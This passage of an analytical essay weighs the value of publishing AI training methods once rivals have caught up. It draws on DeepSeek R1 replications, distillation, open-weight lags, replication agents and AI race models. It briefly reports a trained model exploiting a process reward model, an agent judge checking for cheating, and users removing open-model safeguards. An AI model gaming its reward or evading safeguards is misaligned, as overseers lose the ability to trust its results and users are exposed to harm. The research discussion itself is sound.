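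The same thing happens in the earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced. Transformers needed about an eighth of the computing power that LSTMs did to reach a modest level of accuracy, but only a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. Most of the smaller improvements the researchers tested gave about the same saving at every scale. The largest models in these experiments had under 30 million parameters, so figures for modern models are extrapolations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were increasing their computing power and looking for such methods. If so, a leader with far more chips than its rival would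 tend to have insights whose value the rival can't yet measure.

### What failed attempts are worth

Other teams also cannot learn from a finished model about the approaches its developer tried and abandoned. Knowing about them can save another team months. DeepSeek described two abandoned approaches in its first R1 paper.

DeepSeek tried a process reward model, a network that scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. It found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was right. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labelling would have been too slow at the scale required. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scores. Process rewards helped choose among finished answers, but DeepSeek decided that their benefit in training did not justify the extra computing power.

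The other was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. DeepMind's AlphaGo had used it successfully to play Go. DeepSeek split each answer into parts, used a second network to guide the search, and trained both the model and the guiding network on the solutions the search found. But text has vastly more possible continuations than a board game has moves. DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore from each point, and the search then tended to settle on mediocre solutions. DeepSeek also had difficulty training the guiding network to judge unfinished answers accurately, so repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model.

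Both ideas were serious candidates for how o1 worked, so this page or so of text probably redirected a lot of effort. It was less useful to OpenAI, which already had a working method. A rival that has caught up gains little from learning which approaches failed on the way to a method it already has. It can gain more from learning about the leader's later failures, such as an extension of the method that looked promising in small runs but failed in a large one.

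A published failure can also mislead. DeepSeek warned that its results did not rule out either approach as a way to produce a good reasoning model. In *VAPO*, for example, ordinary PPO collapsed and scored only 5 per cent on the 2024 AIME because the network that predicts rewards had failed to learn properly. With that network trained in advance and six other changes, the same general approach scored 60 per cent. A team that had read only that PPO fails might have dropped a method that later did better than GRPO.

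### How much searching could a full account save?

Company accounts give a rough idea of how much developers spend on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026) compared MiniMax, Z.ai and OpenAI in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on computing for research and development when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For OpenAI, Epoch AI used its own earlier estimate for 2024.

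Denain and Wu estimated the computing power behind each company's released models, converted it into dollars and compared it with total research spending. The last two columns below, a simple calculation from their figures, show how much of the original spending another company would still need if a full account of the methods let it skip half or all of the spending outside the final runs.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs | Cost left if half of the rest is unnecessary | Cost left if all of it is |
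|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 55% | 10% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 56% | 12% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 61% | 23% |

The last column is an upper limit on the saving, and no paper could reach it. Spending outside the final runs covers a company's whole research programme, not one method. It includes basic research, models the company never released, and making synthetic training data, which a follower would still need. If a full account made half of this spending unnecessary, which is only a guess, the follower's computing bill would fall by a little under half. A rival at parity would save less, because it has already paid for its own search. The figures are in dollars, but a follower with plenty of chips might care more about the months saved.

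The estimates are rough because Denain and Wu had to assume what the companies paid for chips and how efficiently they used them. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and without the Hailuo models MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent.

If followers already learn most of what they need from leaders, they should spend a larger share of their budget on final training runs and less on experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, since the share it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Z.ai's figure is at least consistent with followers still having to work out many training methods themselves. If they do, a full account of the leaders'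 methods would help them a lot.

### How to test for equal knowledge

Researchers can compare two methods better by giving both the same base model, problems and computing power than by comparing two products. They should then repeat the comparison with a much larger computing budget. In the invented example, the methods tie at 4,000 chip-hours but differ by 9 points at 16,000. Each method needs several runs to reduce the effect of luck, and the models should get many attempts at each problem. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often raised the share of mathematics problems a model solved at the first attempt while lowering the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Two models can therefore tie on the usual first-attempt score but differ in the range of problems they can solve at all.

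Published ablations, experiments that add or remove one component at a time, show which parts of a recipe matter. The ScaleRL experiments show that the results depend on the starting recipe, so a developer should both add components to a plain recipe and remove them from a complete one. The gains from separate improvements also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got a factor of 21.7 when they multiplied the savings from each improvement, but the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9.

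Replication by a third party is the most convincing evidence that a recipe is complete. *DAPO* reports that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 per cent on the AIME, compared with DeepSeek's 47. Adding five techniques raised the score to 50. Some of the 17-point gap may come from different training problems, but it suggests that in early 2025 DeepSeek knew things about its own method that a competent reader of its paper did not. The day after R1's release, Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) had noted that the paper left out the training data, the exact form of the rewards and the software infrastructure.

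A replication can also make a recipe look worse than it is. For their version of DeepSeek's method, Khatri and colleagues set the limit on updates to the common value of 0.2, not the 10 that DeepSeek used to train R1. They found that a similar limit in DAPO affected the performance ceiling, so their comparison may underrate DeepSeek's actual method.

In closed parity, none of this evidence is public. Mark Chen could recognise some of OpenAI's core ideas in R1 because DeepSeek had published its method. If neither company publishes, they can't make this comparison unless both trust an outside body with their methods. OpenAI had this problem before it announced GPT-2. It wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that it had been unsure whether, or how quickly, other laboratories could match the model, and that private results make it hard to coordinate releases.

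### Who should judge?

The company that holds a secret method usually has to judge whether a rival knows it too, and its interests make it a poor judge. Researchers who want credit for their work may treat a similar score as proof that the rival knows the method. Executives who want to protect a product can always find some detail that the rival probably lacks, and they will usually be right. A company could limit both biases by writing down, before anyone catches up, what evidence would persuade it that a rival has the method.

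There is a further problem when several companies hold the same insight, even if all of them want only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the action, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful, it still happens whenever one member is too optimistic. When each member has a probability $p$ of making that mistake and there are $n$ members, the probability that somebody acts is

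$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Suppose that publication would do harm equal to one standard deviation of the error in the holders' estimates. A single holder then has a 16 per cent chance of publishing by mistake. The chance that at least one holder does so is 29 per cent with two holders and about 50 per cent with four. Parity therefore makes a mistaken publication more likely just by adding a holder, even if the new holder is no more careless than the first.

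Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each holder ask what it would believe if its own estimate were the most favourable in the group, since that is when its decision makes a difference. In their main example, where the action is as likely to be good as bad, each of two holders should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 standard deviations. With four holders, the threshold is 1 standard deviation. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also suggested that members who still disagree should let the group or an existing institution decide.

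The 2016 paper describes how the physicist Joseph Rotblat had to guess what his rivals knew. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that others were doing similar experiments, but he told nobody. When war broke out, he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat.

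The curse may be weaker among AI companies than the model implies. They read the same papers and test the same products, so they probably make similar errors, which would reduce the risk that a second holder adds. They also profit from secrecy, which the model leaves out, and their record so far suggests that they publish too little for commercial reasons at least as often as they publish too much by mistake. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues more broadly that history does not clearly favour holding back, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. In *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepted the theory but thought that markets, laws and negotiations usually kept the problem under control. He made exceptions for new technologies, poorly regulated areas and small chances of disaster, and he expected future AI to combine all three.

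The bias can also be toward secrecy. If the leading companies published a method only when all of them consented, the most worried company would decide for the rest, and they would keep secret some methods that they ought to publish.

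## What does a late recipe give to weaker actors?

Leading companies can usually afford to work out what a rival keeps secret, even if it takes months. A university group or a small start-up often can't, so a published method could save it far more time. But weaker actors may also lack other things they need to use the method, which a paper can't provide.

A team that wants to train a reasoning model with reinforcement learning needs a base model that already solves some of the problems, because otherwise none of its attempts will earn a reward. It also needs computing power, a large set of problems with answers that a program can check, engineers who can keep a long training run stable, and a recipe. Different kinds of release meet different needs:

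| What the team needs | A published recipe | Released weights | Published reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Saves some failed runs | Save the original training | Replace much of the reinforcement learning |
| A strong base model | No help | Supply one | No help |
| Problems with answers | Describes them, but seldom includes them | No help | Usually include them |
| Engineering skill | Some help, more if it comes with code | Enough to run and adjust the model | Enough for simple imitation training |
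| Knowledge of the method | Supplies it | Provide a working example | Make it less necessary |

A recipe is therefore most useful to a team that already has nearly everything else it needs. The spread of an earlier generation of models gives some evidence of how many weaker actors are in that position.

### How GPT-3 spread

In 2022 Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study for Rethink Priorities, examined how other organisations came to have models like GPT-3, the text generator that OpenAI had described in a paper in May 2020. Cottier covered nine models, including GPT-3, and estimated when the developer finished each one, what the computing cost and how many people worked on it. Many of the figures are his best guesses.

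DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. But it took 23 months for anyone trying to copy GPT-3 to succeed and offer the weights to others. Meta did so with OPT-175B in May 2022. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had also tried but had not yet succeeded.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
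| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's, partly because it used newer chips that were up to six times as efficient. Some of the savings from waiting therefore don't depend on what anyone publishes.

Cottier concluded that computing power had been the main obstacle and expertise the second, though a team could to some extent make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. He thought only the top three to seven laboratories had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3 on a computing budget of about 2 million dollars. With about 10 million dollars, a team could pay for more failed attempts and might have needed only four people with two years of relevant experience between them. He was 85 per cent confident that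 no university, very small company or independent group had publicly produced such a model on its own.

In the cases Cottier studied, a lack of algorithmic insight was not a serious obstacle, but developers had already published most of the relevant insights. His study therefore doesn't show that recipes do little for weaker actors, or how long those actors would have taken if the leaders had kept everything secret. He estimated that without OpenAI's papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of scale, it would have taken six months for anyone else to make the same discoveries, with a range of one to 18 months. He also judged that OpenAI and DeepMind had delayed two important papers by four and nine months, and that both delays probably slowed the spread significantly.

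Publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up other developers more than donated computing power or open-source tools did. DeepMind and Google already had the staff, data and chips, and mainly needed to learn how useful such a model would be. A late recipe can't have that effect, because two developers have already demonstrated the capability by then.

Far more people gained access to model weights than gained the ability to train a model. Cottier estimated that once Meta and others had released GPT-3-like models, hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run one themselves. Even the largest deployment he considered realistic would have cost about a fifth as much in computing as developing the model.

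### How long would a weaker actor have to wait for the weights?

An actor that only wants to use a capability can wait for an open-weight model that has it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this wait as the number of days between an open-weight model's release and that of the first publicly available closed model with the same score on a general index. R1 was 130 days behind. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

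Other measures of general ability give similar results. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its index, compared with the three months it reported in October 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a lag of about 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans.

Weaker actors wait longer for some capabilities. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on a cybersecurity index, matching the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In August, the UK AI Security Institute had estimated a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open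 models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones.

Many weaker actors don't have the hardware to run the largest open models. Epoch AI's collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. For somebody with one such card, the realistic wait is closer to a year than to four months.

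These lags limit what a late recipe is worth to an actor that only wants to use the capability. Suppose a small company would need six months to turn OpenAI's recipe into a working model, and someone will release equally capable weights in four. The company would do better to wait, and it would save the cost of training. But the lags might grow if the leaders became more secretive, because open-weight developers keep up partly by learning from the leaders' papers and outputs.

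Open-weight releases also omit much about how the models were trained. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires. A recipe is therefore still useful to an actor that wants to train its own model.

### Who could follow R1's recipe?

After DeepSeek released R1, many teams tried to repeat its training on a smaller scale. The cheapest attempts covered very narrow tasks. Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, and several colleagues released TinyZero, which applied the R1-Zero method to a game where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For under 30 dollars of computing, a model with 3 billion parameters learned to try combinations and check them. Their smallest model, with half a billion parameters, only guessed. TinyZero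 let students study the method cheaply, but it did not produce a model that reasons well about anything else.

Hugging Face's Open-R1 project set out in January 2025 to rebuild all of R1's training in public. The first stage, training a model to imitate R1's reasoning traces without reinforcement learning, took four months. The resulting 7-billion-parameter model, released in May, roughly matched the model of that size that DeepSeek had made in the same way.

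*DAPO* appeared eight weeks after R1 and tackled the harder part, reinforcement learning on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its first run, with plain GRPO, fell well short of DeepSeek's result. The researchers then found out what was going wrong and added one change after another:

| Change | Purpose | Score on the 2024 AIME afterwards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain GRPO) | – | 30 |
| Ignore attempts that hit the length limit | Avoids punishing sound but unfinished reasoning | 36 |
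| Loosen the upper limit on updates | Keeps the attempts varied | 38 |
| Penalise overlong attempts gradually | Makes the signal about length less noisy | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Lets long attempts count for more | 42 |
| Replace questions that all attempts get right or all get wrong | Leaves only questions that provide a training signal | 50 |

The second change shows how a small detail can hold up a team. With the usual limit of 0.2, one update can raise a word's probability from 1 per cent to only 1.2 per cent, while a word at 90 per cent can rise almost to certainty. The model therefore rarely tries unlikely words, and its attempts at a question soon become nearly identical. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 0.28. DeepSeek published its own, much looser setting only in the *Nature* version of its paper, six months after *DAPO*. By then other teams could already read that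 loosening the limit helped, so DeepSeek's late disclosure of its setting was probably of little use to them.

The DAPO team also supplied training code and data, the two things that weaker actors missed most in DeepSeek's release. It published 17,000 mathematics problems and made all the answers whole numbers so that a simple program can check them. For example, if the original answer was a fraction with a square root, a language model rewrote the question to ask for the sum of the numbers in that expression.

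But the people who did this work came from ByteDance, one of the world's largest internet companies, and from university groups working with it, so they were not weaker actors in the usual sense. Open-Reasoner-Zero, another early replication on the same Qwen model, came from Tsinghua University and the well-funded start-up StepFun. It slightly exceeded DeepSeek's score with about a tenth of the training steps, and it used PPO instead of GRPO. R1's recipe thus reached smaller groups in two steps. Companies with plenty of chips first filled in what DeepSeek had left out, and their code and data then made replication much easier for everyone else.

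This sequence also left OpenAI with less to contribute by publishing late. A university group that wanted to train a model to reason about mathematics in April 2025 already had DeepSeek's paper, several open Qwen models, and working code with a matching set of problems. The group would have had little need for a full account of o1 to get started, though that account might have shown it how to go further.

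### Recipe or reasoning traces?

For a team with a fairly small model, traces from a stronger model have usually been worth more than a recipe. The following results all come from 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, though the teams scored them in slightly different ways:

| Training | Score on the 2024 AIME (%) |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning by DeepSeek | 47 |
| Reinforcement learning by Open-Reasoner-Zero | 48 |
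| Reinforcement learning by DAPO | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning by VAPO | 60 |
| s1: imitation of 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini | 57 |
| Imitation of about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's work on R1 | 73 |

DeepSeek trained both models, so its comparison (47 against 73 per cent) is the most direct. TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026) stresses how simple the better method was, since it only imitated filtered outputs and used no reinforcement learning.

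A likely reason for the difference is that R1 is about twenty times as large as the student. During training, R1 had found ways of reasoning that a smaller model would seldom find by chance, and the student could learn them directly from R1's traces.

The s1 model, from a team led by Stanford researchers, shows how little compute imitation can require. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven chip-hours. That figure excludes most of what the result depended on. Google had paid to develop the model that generated the reasoning traces used for training, and Alibaba had paid to develop the Qwen model that was trained on them. The s1 team also raised the final score by making the model reason for longer before it answered.

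The choice of teacher model also affects how well a student performs. *Not All Correct Answers Are Equal* compares student models trained on verified traces from different teachers. Students of the best teacher, AM-Thinking-v1, scored 84.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 72.2 per cent on the 2025 exam. The team released two of its collections of traces, so others can train on them without running a large model themselves. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own experiments, student models learned more from exact traces than from summaries.

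Both weaker and stronger actors rely on distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls it standard practice in the industry. Nvidia distilled its latest Nemotron models largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the non-profit institute Ai2 used a mixture of open and closed models to train its Olmo series. Strong open-weight teacher models are now easy to find, so a developer no longer needs outputs from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to distil a good model.

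Imitation may be losing some of its advantage, however. According to *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, imitation had more effect before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, because it then accounted for more of a model's total improvement. A student model also needs a teacher model that is better at the task. A start-up that wants the best model in a specialised field, such as checking a rare kind of engineering design, may find no such teacher. It would then have to run reinforcement learning on its own problems, and a recipe would help it more than another million mathematics traces.

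### How much comes from the base model?

Most of the replications used Qwen models, and experiments in 2025 showed that the choice of model strongly affects the results. Gandhi and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on TinyZero's number game with the same reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen reached about 60 per cent accuracy and Meta's Llama about 30. Qwen already had useful habits that Llama seldom showed, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of those habits before the reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen, even if the examples ended in wrong answers.

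In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model with rewards that they assigned at random. Its score on a standard set of problems rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points when they rewarded correct answers. Llama models and Ai2's Olmo models mostly gained little or nothing from random rewards. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something Qwen could already do. For example, the model wrote out its calculations as computer code much more often after the training.

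Qwen may also have seen some of the test problems before. Other researchers found that a Qwen model could often complete questions from the same test after reading only the first part, but could not complete questions written after the model's release. Part of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning could therefore be better recall.

These results make it harder to judge how much a recipe helps. If a weaker actor applies a new recipe to a Qwen model and its scores rise by 20 points, much of the gain may come from Alibaba's earlier training. The recipe may also be sound even if it fails to improve a different model. A developer that published late could make its recipe easier to judge by reporting results for several base models, including one it did not train.

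DeepSeek's advice to start from a large, capable model supports the same conclusion. An actor without a good base model gains more from the release of one than from any account of how to train it further. But as freely available base models improve, more actors lack only the recipe. Open weights can therefore make a late recipe more valuable to actors who want to build on a model, while reducing its value to those who want to use one.

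### Training from scratch on a small budget

A weaker actor could also train its own base model, and training small ones has become much cheaper. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch for about $6,900 of computing. The team used RTX 5090 gaming cards, running 24 for ten days and then 96 for another week. On an average of 15 benchmarks, the model beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and came close to its successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

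The Puro-2B team published its code, data, weights and intermediate versions. It argues that earlier open recipes were "open to the world but out of reach" because few groups could pay to follow them. It estimates that repeating the training of SmolLM3-3B, a fully documented model from Hugging Face, would cost about $719,000. SmolLM3-3B is larger than Puro-2B, so the comparison somewhat overstates Puro-2B's savings.

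One of the team's experiments shows how much money knowing the method can save a poor laboratory. In the second part of training, the researchers presented the better data later and averaged several late versions of the model. Based on a curve fitted to their other runs, they estimated that reaching the same performance without these techniques would have cost 2.4 times as much, or about 16,500 dollars. A group with a fixed budget gets a better model from such a recipe, and it may never have had the money for the experiments needed to find the techniques itself.

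The 6,900 dollars covers only the two training phases, not the smaller experiments the team used to choose its data and methods. An investment company also lent the team computing power. The resulting model is very small and about as good as one Alibaba released in 2024. The base model for R1 cost nearly 900 times as much. Cheap training lets many more groups study how models learn, but it doesn't bring them close to the frontier.

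### AI agents that replicate papers

A shortage of skilled engineers may soon matter less than a shortage of chips. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an AI agent called Faraday to repeat experiments from published papers. They created 310 tasks by removing one results figure at a time from 100 well-known papers. The agent reads the rest of the paper and has one hour, using a seventh of a modern data-centre chip, to reproduce the missing figure by running an experiment. If the original experiment was too large for that, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version.

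Faraday is based on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, and it directs a much larger coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5. The researchers trained it on 242 tasks from machine-learning papers. Another AI system scored each attempt between 0 and 1, based on whether the agent had really tested the paper's claim, whether it had cheated, and how closely its figures matched the paper's. They trained it with a variant of GRPO, an algorithm DeepSeek had published, so an open recipe helped build a tool for following other recipes.

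The judge scored Faraday higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex alone on 73 per cent of machine-learning tasks of the kind Faraday had trained on, and on 60 per cent of 68 new tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences. On the new tasks, Faraday's average score was 6 per cent higher than Claude's and 8 per cent higher than Codex's. The researchers also paid 20 specialists to rank attempts by different agents, and the specialists preferred Faraday's attempts where the judge had scored them higher.

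Falck and colleagues' tasks use an hour on part of one chip, while training a reasoning model involves failures that appear only after days on hundreds of chips. The papers in the tasks are also well known, so the agents' underlying models may have been trained on text describing the missing results. But ByteDance's researchers spent much of their time on GRPO working out what a paper had left out, and Falck and colleagues chose their tasks to train this skill. An agent that can do it reliably would be especially useful to a group with chips but few experienced engineers.

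### Does a recipe become more valuable if agents can follow it?

Agents could shorten both the time an actor needs to absorb a recipe and the time it needs to find the method without one. The recipe becomes less valuable whenever agents take more months off independent discovery than off absorption. The hypothetical university group described earlier needs 18 months alone and six with a recipe, so the recipe saves it 12 months. If agents halve only the time it takes to follow the recipe, the saving rises to 15 months. If they halve both times, it falls to six.

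Falck and colleagues give a reason to expect both times to fall. A paper leaves out much of the research behind it, so anyone who replicates it has to make guesses and test them, as in original research. They see replication as a step towards agents that can make discoveries over long periods. If they are right, an agent that is good at filling gaps in a recipe will also become fairly good at working without the recipe.

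Agents can do the work of engineers, but they still need chips for their experiments, and discovering a method independently takes many more experiments than following instructions. Even the companies that Denain and Wu examined used most of their research computing power for things other than final training runs. A university group with a few dozen chips doesn't have enough computing power for such a search, however many agents it has. For that group, agents would reduce the time needed to absorb a published recipe more than the time needed to discover one, so the recipe would become more valuable.

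A well-funded follower, by contrast, could have agents direct hundreds of experiments at once and might find the method within weeks. A recipe would then probably save it little time, even if it could learn to use it in a few days.

As recipes become easier to absorb, more actors can also use them. An organisation with money and chips but no AI researchers gains nothing from a paper on reinforcement learning today. If AI agents can turn the paper into a working training run for it, the organisation moves into Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". A developer deciding to publish an old method should therefore consider who will be able to use it in two years, as well as who can use it now.

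### What would different weaker actors do with it?

Most weaker actors mean no harm. Mozilla's report mentions a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Leading companies are unlikely to release weights that fit such needs exactly, so these groups need to know how to train or adapt a model themselves. A late recipe is nearly as useful to them as an early one.

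Benign actors also have fewer alternatives to a published recipe. OpenAI and other companies forbid customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models, and a university is more likely to respect that rule than a group that already plans to break the law. Withholding the recipe may therefore hinder benign actors more than malicious ones.

A hostile actor usually wants a working capability, and open weights are the quickest way to get one. Semafor notes that users can remove an open model's safeguards, and DeepSeek also warned that further training could weaken R1's built-in protections. People can already do harm with an open-weight model without learning how its developer trained it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. Where such a model exists, a training recipe adds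 little to what an attacker can do immediately.

The recipe adds the ability to adapt an open model and improve it beyond what its developer released. This matters for misuse mainly when the open model can't already do what an attacker needs, for instance because its developer kept dangerous material out of its training. It also matters more in fields where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, since reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards depends on such a check. Some computer security tasks can be checked this way, but the recipe is less useful for work that requires slow physical experiments, which mostly can't be.

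Even with the recipe, an attacker needs chips, staff and a good base model, so a small criminal group would gain little for now. Cottier thought efforts to limit dangerous uses of AI should focus on computing power, because it was the main obstacle to developing large models and the easiest one to govern. He still favoured some effort to limit the spread of important algorithmic insights. If agents make engineering skill easy to obtain and open base models keep improving, computing power will be one of the few obstacles left, and a developer's decision about publishing an old recipe will depend more on who has access to chips.

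## How does disclosure at parity affect the race between leading developers?

A training method published after competitors catch up may save another leading developer little time, but it also shows how far ahead or behind the publisher is. If OpenAI had published a full account of o1 in February 2025, DeepSeek might have learned little about reinforcement learning. It would still have learned whether OpenAI had needed ten times as much computing power as DeepSeek to get the same scores, or only a tenth as much, and so whether the two companies were really level.

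Competitors already know part of what a paper would reveal, because anyone can test a model that is on sale. When OpenAI released Astra, Raschka judged it to be at the frontier on coding tasks but not far ahead of its rivals, according to the translation by 华尔街见闻. A paper adds what tests don't show, such as costs, failures and how much further the method might go. Competitors may also take the decision to publish as a sign that the company has moved on to something better.

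The effect of disclosure on the race matters for safety because a company that feels pressure from competitors can often gain time by testing less. Two formal models lead to different conclusions about whether competitors should know how close they are to each other.

### A race that the slightly better team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability $c$ between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. If $e = 1$, a team considers a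 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams, with enmity $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$, both know that team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.4. B has nothing to lose by cutting its safety almost to zero, which would give it a score of nearly 1.4. A can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety is at most 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 90 per cent. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

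If each team knows only its own capability, A can't tell how close B is. In this example of the model, each team then chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. For A that is 0.75, and the chance of disaster is only 25 per cent. Learning that B is close makes A much more reckless. But if B's capability were 0.3, knowing this would let A choose complete safety, and the risk would fall from 25 per cent to zero.

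The paper's formulas also give the average risk over all possible capabilities, again with $e = 1$ and $\mu = 2$:

| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% |
| Only their own | 33% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% |

With two teams, making private knowledge public adds about 8 percentage points to the risk. Adding a third team raises the risk by 11 points even when all capabilities are public. Publishing a training method late could therefore do more harm by helping a third developer catch up with the two leaders than through anything the leaders learn about each other.

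Even in this model, public knowledge sometimes lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, two teams face a 56 per cent risk if each knows only its own capability, and a 42 per cent risk if each also knows the other's.

### What if a small lead doesn't settle the race?

Research involves luck, and a slightly weaker team sometimes finishes first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added this to the model, which they applied to states competing for a dangerous military technology. If $k$ is a competitor's capability minus its safety, competitor $i$ beats competitor $j$ with probability

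$$P_i = \frac{\exp(m k_i)}{\exp(m k_i)+\exp(m k_j)}$$

The number $m$ measures the decisiveness of the race. At $m = 0$ the result is a coin toss, and as $m$ grows the model approaches the earlier one, in which the higher score always wins.

Suppose two companies know that they are exactly level, and the enmity is 1. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount $x$, its chance of winning rises by about $mx/4$. A win is worth $s$ on average, so this raises the company's expected payoff by $msx/4$. But the cut also makes its AI more likely to fail if it wins, and because it already had a 50 per cent chance of winning, this lowers its expected payoff by $x/2$. The two effects balance when $s = 2/m$, and for $m$ below 2 both companies choose complete safety.

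| Decisiveness ($m$) | Chance of winning after cutting safety by 0.1 alone | Safety that both choose | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.1 | 90% |

A known tie is harmless in the table's first row, but in the last row it is nearly as dangerous as in the older model. The table assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If both companies' systems contribute equally to the risk, each company benefits less from its own caution, and the safety levels in the last three rows fall by half.

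Emery-Xu and colleagues also simulated races between competitors of unequal capability. When enmity was high, public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only if $m$ was above about 6. Below that, public knowledge was safer on average, partly because competitors who discover that they are far apart stop racing. Companies at parity would discover that they are close, so they don't get that benefit. For them, the case for openness depends almost entirely on low decisiveness.

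Nobody has measured $m$ for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low in new fields, where extra effort has uncertain results, and high when a technology refines an existing one. For a single model release it is probably low, since R1 matched o1 within months and both companies stayed in business. It would be much higher if the first company to automate AI research could keep its lead permanently. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading laboratories regularly published capabilities results and still invested in safety, which the older model would not predict. They also warned against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

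### Evidence from history and the laboratory

Their paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of the build-up. Pachocki had a similar motive for disclosing Astra's approximate depth, since he feared rivals would overreact to a mistaken report.

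Sputnik had the opposite effect. The Soviet Union openly demonstrated its satellite in October 1957, American leaders saw that they were close behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite programme. These cases show that both reactions can happen, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model, and politics alone could explain each one.

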